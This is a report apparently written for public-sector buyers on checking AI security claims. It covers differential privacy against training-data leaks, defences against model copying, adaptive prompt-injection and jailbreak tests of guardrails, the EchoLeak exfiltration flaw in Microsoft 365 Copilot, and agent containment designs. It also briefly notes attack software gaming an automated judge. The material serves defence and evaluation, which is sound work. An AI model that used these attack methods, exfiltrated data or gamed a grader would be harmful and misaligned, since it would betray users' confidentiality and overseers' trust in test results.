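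## Can protection against data leaks and model copying be specified and checked?

A finished model can leak its training data even if nobody has tampered with it. A developer can limit the leak with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which a contract can state in numbers and an auditor can partly check. Defences against model copying are weaker. Most only make copying slower or more expensive, or help the owner prove it afterwards.

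### How training data leaks

A model usually does better on records from its training set than on new ones, and membership inference exploits the difference. The attacker submits a record, measures the model's loss (how far its answer is from the correct one), and guesses that the record was in the training set if the loss is below a chosen threshold. The attack's true-positive rate is the share of training records it identifies, and its false-positive rate is the share of other records it wrongly flags.

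Language models can also reproduce training text word for word. In a common test, the tester gives the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly verbatim passages from commercial models, and in a few cases whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

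An agency that supplied documents for training can run such a test on them. If the model outputs their text, the agency has proof of a leak, but if it doesn't, a different prompt might still extract the text. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) found that only 0.03% of samples in a test on book text were extractable when the service limited queries and the developer had tuned the model against verbatim copying. This is a good result, but it covers only the attacks tried and doesn't guarantee that others would fail.

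Membership inference is a better basis for a guarantee than data extraction because it is easier for the attacker. Someone who can't tell whether a record was in the training set can't extract that record either, as Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues point out in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022).

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. The procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result:

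> Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D₁ and D₂ are two datasets that differ by one record, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

For a buyer, the useful consequence is a limit on every membership test, including those nobody has invented yet:

> true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

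The table shows the limit for an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which is no limit at all. (The 99.97% comes from applying the definition with the two datasets swapped.)

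Suppose an employer runs a membership test on 1,000 job applicants, ten of whom were patients at an addiction clinic that trained a model on its records. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the test wrongly flags about ten of the other 990. If ε is 1, it flags on average no more than 0.27 of the ten patients, so fewer than 3% of the flagged applicants are patients. If ε is 8, the test could flag all ten, and about half of those flagged would be patients. Real attacks may identify far fewer patients than the limit allows, so a model with ε = 8 may leak little, but the guarantee is too weak to establish that.

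To train a model this way, developers usually use DP-SGD. At each step, the software works out how each record would change the weights, scales down any change that exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. A separate calculation then gives the ε for the whole training run.

### NIST's guidelines

NIST wrote SP 800-226 to help organisations judge suppliers' claims about differential privacy. The draft, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid with ε at the top. Each layer depends on those below it, which include the correctness of the software, access control and how the organisation collects data. The final edition (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) keeps the pyramid and a list of "privacy hazards", and NIST says the changes mainly make the wording more precise.

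Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that values near the top of that range do not always protect people.

Near and Darais consider the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record, to be in many ways more important than ε. Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on letters, and one claimant has written 40 of them. A guarantee of ε = 1 per letter hides whether any single letter was in the training set. For all 40 letters together, ε adds up to 40, which guarantees practically nothing. Near and Darais recommend guaranteeing privacy per person by default.

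The ε values also add up when a supplier trains on the same data repeatedly. Twelve monthly releases with ε = 1 each can amount to ε = 12, so a contract should set one limit for all releases. It should also require a δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise, a procedure that publishes one random person's full record could satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

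Differential privacy covers only what the model learned in training. It doesn't protect the original records from theft or prevent an assistant from disclosing a file it has permission to read, for example after a prompt injection. An agency that doesn't need a model trained on its records can forbid such training, but it then has to trust the supplier to comply.

### The loss of quality

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. It was then the largest openly available model trained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the model's privacy guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table compares the model's scores with those of an ordinary Google model of the same size and the much older GPT-2.

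| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that it performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. But they found no memorised text when they ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some.

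The unit of privacy here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a person whose details appear in all seven copies, adding the ε values gives ε = 14.

A supplier can also limit differential privacy to fine-tuning. This leaves the original training data unprotected, but it may be enough for an agency whose own records are used only for fine-tuning. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured the loss of accuracy for a LLaMA model with a billion weights. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model classified 90.1% of news articles correctly. With differential privacy, accuracy fell to 75.3% at ε = 3 and 77.1% at ε = 8. A buyer who accepted the much weaker guarantee at ε = 8 would have gained less than two percentage points.

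The loss may be smaller for simpler systems. Near and Darais advise that differential privacy works best with simple models and very large training sets. Many systems that classify forms or payments fit that description better than a chatbot does.

### When the stated ε is wrong

A supplier derives ε from a proof about an algorithm, but its software may not implement the algorithm correctly. A privacy audit checks for such errors by running membership tests. If any test achieves a higher true-positive rate than the stated ε and δ allow, the supplier's claim is false.

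In 2022, Tramèr and colleagues audited a published training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers claimed ε = 0.21 for a classifier of handwritten digits. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the usual images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one mislabelled digit, then measured each model's loss on the extra image. The loss fell below the threshold for 4,922 of the models trained with the extra image and 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of 28 to 1. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1. Even after a very generous allowance for chance, the true ε must be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

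The cause was a coding error. The software processed images in batches of 4,096 and underestimated each image's influence by that factor, so it added far too little noise. The developers accepted the finding and began correcting the software. Two of them, Near and Darais, later wrote NIST's guidelines, so even experts can make this kind of mistake.

The case was not unusual. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 errors that broke the libraries' privacy guarantees. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, keeps the random noise the same, and checks whether the record's influence exceeds the declared limit. The check is quick and shows where the error is, but the inspector needs the code. Near and Darais's advice to choose well-tested libraries over custom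 software is still sensible, but a buyer should also ask for the version number and the results of a check like this one.

A supplier could instead provide a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular algorithm, without revealing the data. Cebere and colleagues point out that such a proof does not show that the algorithm itself is private.

### Auditing with a single training run

Training thousands of models is affordable for handwritten digits but not for a large commercial system. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that requires training only one model. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses from the model's behaviour which canaries were included. If the privacy guarantee holds and δ is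 negligible, the expected share of correct guesses is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1.

An agency that supplies the training data could do this itself. It might invent 1,000 claimants, toss a coin to decide whether to include each one in the data, and keep the results secret. If the supplier promised ε = 1 and the agency guesses more than about 770 of the results correctly, it can reject the promise with 95% confidence. A lower score would be weak evidence that the supplier kept the promise, because single-run audits that use only the finished model's answers miss much of the leakage.

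Auditors with access to the training run can do much better. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in software with a claimed ε of 8. They compared their method with two earlier ones, by Steinke and colleagues (2023) and by Mahloujifar and colleagues (2025). Each method gives a minimum value for ε, so it detects an error only if that value is above 8.

| Software | True ε | 2023 method | 2025 method | 2026 method |
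|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Too little noise for each record's influence | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as calculated | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records used twice as often as calculated | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The 2026 method caught all three errors, the 2025 method two and the 2023 method none. Even the best method would probably miss a true ε of 9. It also requires the auditor to see the noisy update at every training step, and the supplier has to arrange this access before training begins. The 5,000 canaries in this experiment reduced accuracy by about 1%.

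An auditor can also wrongly accuse an honest supplier. Many auditors try several thresholds and report the one that makes the leak look worst. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that this can raise the false alarm rate from the stated 5% to about 19%. When they recalculated the results of five published audits with this mistake, the minimum values for ε fell by 5% to 93%. A contract should therefore require the auditor to fix the statistical method before seeing any scores.

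### Defences against model copying

An attacker can copy a model by training an imitation on its answers. *Caliber* (2026) cites findings that an accurate imitation can be made cheaply even when the exact weights are hard to recover. If a hosted commercial model is copied, the supplier bears most of the loss. A public body has more reason to care if it owns the model, or if a copy would help people evade the model, as with one that produces a tax authority's risk scores.

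Rate limits cap the number of queries from each user. If caseworkers send about 50 queries a day, a limit of 100 won't hinder them, but an attacker with one account would need 200 days to send 20,000. An attacker with 200 accounts would need one day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the system checks who can open an account.

Query monitoring looks for patterns typical of copying. PRADA, for example, measures how far each new query is from the same user's earlier ones and checks whether the distances follow a normal distribution. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that PRADA and similar systems rely on the whole attack coming from one account, but an attacker can spread queries over several accounts and mix them with ordinary ones. Monitors may also flag unusual but legitimate users. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that few monitors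 exist specifically for language models.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's answers that a copy picks up in training. One scheme, ModelShield, instructs a language model to favour certain words. The owner can then test whether those words appear in a suspected copy's answers more often than chance would explain. *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes that this happens only after the copy has been made. *Caliber* reports that some watermarks survive copying, but that paraphrasing the text can erase them.

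| Defence | What the buyer can verify | Effect on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | That the service blocks queries above the limit | Raises the cost; several accounts can get round it |
| Query monitoring | Detection and false alarm rates for simulated attacks | Raises the cost; may miss new or spread-out attacks |
| Watermark | That the owner's test finds it in the model's answers and rarely in other text | Doesn't stop copying; may provide evidence later |

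A buyer can also test these defences together by paying someone to try to copy the model. The contract might state that an independent tester with 20,000 queries shall not produce a copy that agrees with the risk model on more than 80% of 1,000 new tax returns. Half of those returns should be ones the model rates as high-risk. If only 10% were, a useless copy that rated every return low-risk would agree with the model 90% of the time.

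## Do tests of language-model guardrails give results a buyer can rely on?

Most suppliers of language-model assistants say their products have guardrails, which are training, prompts or filters meant to stop a model from accepting or producing forbidden content. Some publish test results in which the guardrails stop 99% or more of attacks. Such a result is good evidence about the attacks in the test but poor evidence about new ones. Researchers who designed attacks for a particular guardrail, or simply kept trying, have usually got past it. Some guardrails make this take more effort, and a buyer can measure how much more.

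### Three kinds of guardrail and the usual test

The cheapest guardrail is a prompt, meaning standing instructions that the operator adds to the text the model reads. A prompt might tell the model to ignore any orders in a grant application. Some prompts mark which text comes from a trusted source, and others repeat the user's request after the outside material.

Training changes the model itself. The developer collects known attacks, pairs each with the response the model should have given, and trains the model further on these examples.

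A filter is a separate program, often a small classifier, that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks any it classes as unsafe. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes flagged queries to a weaker model. Anthropic reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions and that the filter sometimes flags harmless requests.

A buyer can read a prompt or check that a filter is switched on, if the supplier allows it. But neither check shows whether the guardrail works, and nobody can read the effect of training from a model's weights, so the buyer has to rely on tests.

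Developers usually test a guardrail with a fixed list of known attacks and count how many succeed. One popular source is AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. In these, an agent handles emails, bookings and payments, and some of the material contains planted instructions. A fixed list is cheap to run and lets a buyer test all bidders in the same way. But its attacks date from the time of earlier models, and developers may have used the same attacks to build the guardrail.

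The choice of attacks can greatly change a test's result, as government testers showed in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack made the agent carry out the planted instruction in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the simulated tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they had not been designed for.

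### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is out of date, but later research found the same gap in many other defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The 14 researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the USENIX Security conference accepted the paper for 2026.

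Three of the defences were prompts (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), three relied on training (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign), and four were filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor). The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, use a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

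The researchers used adaptive attacks. In most of the tests, software proposed an attack, observed the defended system's response, and used it to propose a better attack. The table shows the results for seven of the defences on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the software had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 simulated scenarios. The success rates are shares of scenarios, and the last column covers only scenarios in which the software succeeded.

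| Defence | Kind | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
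| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence, so a buyer relying on a fixed test would have seen a perfect score for every version. But the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, and in 47% to 81% with one.

The other five defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 96% of cases.

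Keeping the MELON defence secret gave little protection. The attacking software succeeded in 76% of scenarios on a Llama model without any information about MELON, and in 95% with information about how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended and undefended agents. For every challenge, at least one participant succeeded. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and software attempted, the software succeeded in 69% and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. A buyer who pays only for automated testing may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

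These figures don't predict how often attacks would succeed against, say, a city's housing chatbot. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so they gave the attackers ample computing power. For the filters, the attack software also had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. But the results show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that new ones will fail, as was the case with earlier defences for image classifiers.

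The researchers checked every successful attack by hand because automated judges make mistakes. In one test, the attacking software learned to get high scores without achieving the attack's real goal. A buyer should therefore ask who or what decided whether each attack had succeeded before relying on a result.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

A product can also look secure because the tester stopped too early. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had three models attack one another, and copies of themselves, in 21 simulated jobs such as reviewing expenses and drafting replies to support tickets. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see how its earlier attempts had failed, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones. The table gives the share of each defender's 315 contests that the attacker won.

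| Defender | Won in the first round | Won within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The attackers' success rate was still rising when the contests stopped. Much of the increase came from attackers learning from their earlier attempts. In a smaller experiment with 15 attempts per contest, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none. Success also rose when CAISI merely repeated the same attacks, from an average of 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 across five malicious tasks.

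A single average can hide large differences between tasks. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender, Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's secret in 38 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. But Gemini accepted a false claim of authority in 47 contests, and Opus never did. On these results, a clinic worried about confidentiality might choose Gemini, while a research council worried about forged reviews might choose Opus. Buyers should therefore test models on the task they plan to use them for.

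Results for a model may not carry over to a product built on it. In one competition, entrants submitted 20 sets of prompts and software to protect the same model, and the attack success rates differed by up to 26.5 percentage points. A supplier that quotes the model developer's figures is therefore describing a different system from the one it sells, unless both systems use the same prompts and filters.

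The measured success rate also depends on the scoring rule. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successful attacks in 945 contests, but 152 under a broader rule that also counted, for example, forbidden information quoted in a refusal. Their defenders had no real tools and handled only text, so the study measured forbidden answers, not damage. The language-model attackers may also have refused to try some methods a criminal would use.

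### Attack rates for the leading models of 2026

Developers now publish some attack rates in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The technology news site VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports those for Fable 5. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives the share of attacks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted, which the table converts into an attack success rate. All the figures are for prompt injection.

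| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Programming | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | Operating a computer screen, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Programming, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
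| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Indirect prompt injection | Not stated | 2.87% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't show which model is safest, but they show how much a result depends on the test conditions. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a restricted programming environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts. The 0% attack success rate from the programming test is therefore no use to an agency buying an agent that fills in forms on screen.

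Fable 5's 0.41% is much better than the 2.09% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. But a buyer would need to know whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios, and the same goes for GPT-6 Sol's figure. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, but that is the wrong figure for judging an assistant that reads documents from strangers.

A defence can block every attack in an outside firm's test and still fail against an attack the test did not include. Anthropic commissioned a firm to test an automatic safety check in Claude Code, its programming agent. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time, though on a small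 sample. The two results are compatible because the firm's 720 runs did not include Rehberger's attack.

Independent tests also find successful attacks on models that do well in other tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Failure rates differed sharply, and the more capable models were not always more secure. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, but if its result is right, a perfect score for that model on another benchmark would be weak evidence that the model is secure.

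Some impressive figures concern a single attack. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic added a filter that blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is useful evidence that the supplier can respond to an incident, but it does not measure how often jailbreaks in general are blocked.

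Suppliers and researchers may disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only public information. A contract can avoid such a dispute by listing the forbidden outputs in advance and requiring full records of each test.

Published rates also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, five months after Fable 5, and a newer version can be worse in some respects. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved the results, but a government assistant built on the same model might not include them.

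### Do guardrails still raise an attacker's cost?

A guardrail that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth buying, since many attackers give up early. Nasr and colleagues measured how many attempts their software needed to break an agent. Without an added defence, the median was 13 for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for one built on GPT-5 Mini. Adding the defence MELON to the GPT-5 Mini agent raised the median to 110, and in 29% of scenarios the software found no successful attack in 800 attempts. The researchers consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

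Whether 110 attempts is an obstacle depends on the service. Someone using a public chatbot could send 110 messages in an afternoon, and software could send them much faster. A dishonest grant applicant would have to submit 110 applications and wait for each decision, and would learn little from a refusal. An agency can make a guardrail more effective by limiting how often each person can try and how much the system reveals about a failed attempt.

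Limits on the number of attempts work less well if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks and found that they worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. If the agency's assistant runs on a well-known commercial model, an attacker can buy access to the same model, develop the attack there and use few attempts on the agency's system. CAISI also found that attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

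Some improvements take almost no effort. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's prompt, telling it to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. Across six simulated jobs, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two jobs that involved false authority, successful attacks fell from 23 to zero, but models revealed a user's secret just as often as before.

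Other guardrails interfere too much with ordinary use. In Nasr and colleagues' test, PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the most protection, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it. As with spoof detectors, suppliers should therefore report both protection and ordinary task completion for the same settings.

### Can any set of guardrails be complete?

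Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every prompt. Vassilev is first author on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and NIST announced the proof in June 2026. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved.

The main theorem assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. The operator's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if given a proof it can verify.

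The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of this statement.
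3. This search program is short. It needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions, plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. If n is one million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

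Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This inference is open to question, because the unverifiable statement is about how short a program for writing the prompt can be, not about whether the prompt is forbidden. A guardrail can block a prompt without determining how short that program can be. A system that refused every prompt would block all the forbidden ones, although it would be useless. One that accepted only 50 approved questions could be both safe and useful.

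Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, but too large to test with all the resources on Earth. For a buyer, the theorem is less persuasive than this practical limit and Vassilev's observation that people can express a forbidden request in endless ambiguous ways.

A contract for an open-ended assistant should not require the supplier to "prevent all jailbreaks", because no test could confirm compliance and the requirement might deter careful bidders while careless ones accept it. It can instead set a maximum attack success rate under stated conditions and require the supplier to keep looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails. Vassilev recommends this kind of updating. A buyer could also set a deadline for responding to newly published attacks. Any repeat testing after an update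 should cover ordinary tasks as well as security.

The theorem doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. It would apply equally to a product that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten million, so a supplier can't use it to excuse a missed pass mark. It also doesn't give attackers a method for finding a successful prompt, or establish how much harm such a prompt can do. That harm depends partly on what the surrounding software allows the model to do.

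## Can an AI agent be built so that its limits hold when the model is deceived?

Some limits on an agent hold even when an attacker deceives its model, because ordinary software carries out the agent's actions. A buyer can check such limits more reliably than a guardrail. But they make an agent less useful, and they don't stop an attacker from feeding it false information.

### Containing prompt injection

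An agent consists of a model, tools, data and permissions. The model reads text and writes a request, such as "send this letter to this address". The surrounding software checks that the agent has permission and then runs the tool. A guardrail is meant to keep the model from writing harmful requests. Containment restricts what the software will carry out, on the assumption that the model will sometimes write harmful requests.

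In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave its reasons for this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C, one of its technical directors. The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. A language model receives both in a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

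David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special powers that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Designers should therefore assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. David C recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts. Buyers should beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the job.

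### The EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak confidential information by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The email contained hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal files and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

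Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, a program that removed outside links from replies, and a list of approved addresses for images. The researchers got past all three. The list failed because an approved Microsoft service would fetch a page from any address.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

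The attack worked because Copilot had access to private data, read text from strangers and had a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" and warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that it can let an attacker steal data. Blocking Copilot's way to send data out would have stopped EchoLeak. If the employee's software had not loaded outside images or shown outside links, Copilot could still have written the confidential details into its reply, but only the employee would have seen them.

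Excluding outsiders' emails when Copilot answers questions about internal files would also have worked, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict its use of such emails. Reddy and Gujral suggest tagging outside text and telling the model not to obey any instructions in it. This is only a guardrail, and adaptive attacks nearly always beat Spotlighting, a similar guardrail.

It can be hard for a customer to see the routes by which an agent can send data out. OpenAI fixed a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool in August 2025. The request carrying the stolen data came from the service's own servers, so it might not have appeared in a customer's network logs. A buyer of a hosted agent should therefore ask for the supplier's records of outgoing requests.

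### Simple limits

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. David C endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant shouldn't be able to read other people's grant applications or approve a grant while it reads an applicant's text, because the applicant can't do either.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. The table shows four of them, with invented examples.

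| Design | Example | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A chatbot sends the user one of twelve forms | Get the wrong form sent, if the injection is in the user's own message |
| The model fixes its plan before it reads any outside text | An assistant emails today's inspection schedule to a manager | Change the text of the email |
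| A separate model without tools reads each document and returns only "yes" or "no" | An assistant finds this month's invoices among 500 files | Get its own file wrongly counted as an invoice |
| One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | An assistant finds an address in a letter and replies to it | Supply a false address |

Even simple restrictions can help considerably. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with software that rewrote its injections after seeing which ones worked. Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points.

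The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. Without a defence, standard attacks on the same agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list", and in at most 64% when the user named the action. An agency can instruct staff to make specific requests, or buy an agent that accepts only such requests.

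Human approval is the usual limit for actions that are hard to undo, such as making a payment, deleting a record or sending a letter outside the agency. It works only if the person checks each request carefully. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, though they don't measure how often. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each check takes 30 seconds, an officer will spend 100 minutes on checks and be tempted to hurry. An agency can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only for consequential actions. It can also measure fatigue by occasionally inserting a fake unsafe request and recording whether the officer rejects it. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and amount, because a deceived model could write a misleading summary.

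### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a more elaborate design, CaMeL, in 2025. It combines a fixed plan and two models with software that tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with an example much like this invented one, in which a housing officer asks an assistant to find a tenant's email address in the latest repair report and send the tenant an appointment letter.

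1. The planning model sees the officer's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the report. It writes a short program with three steps: get the report, find the address, send the letter.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the report.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
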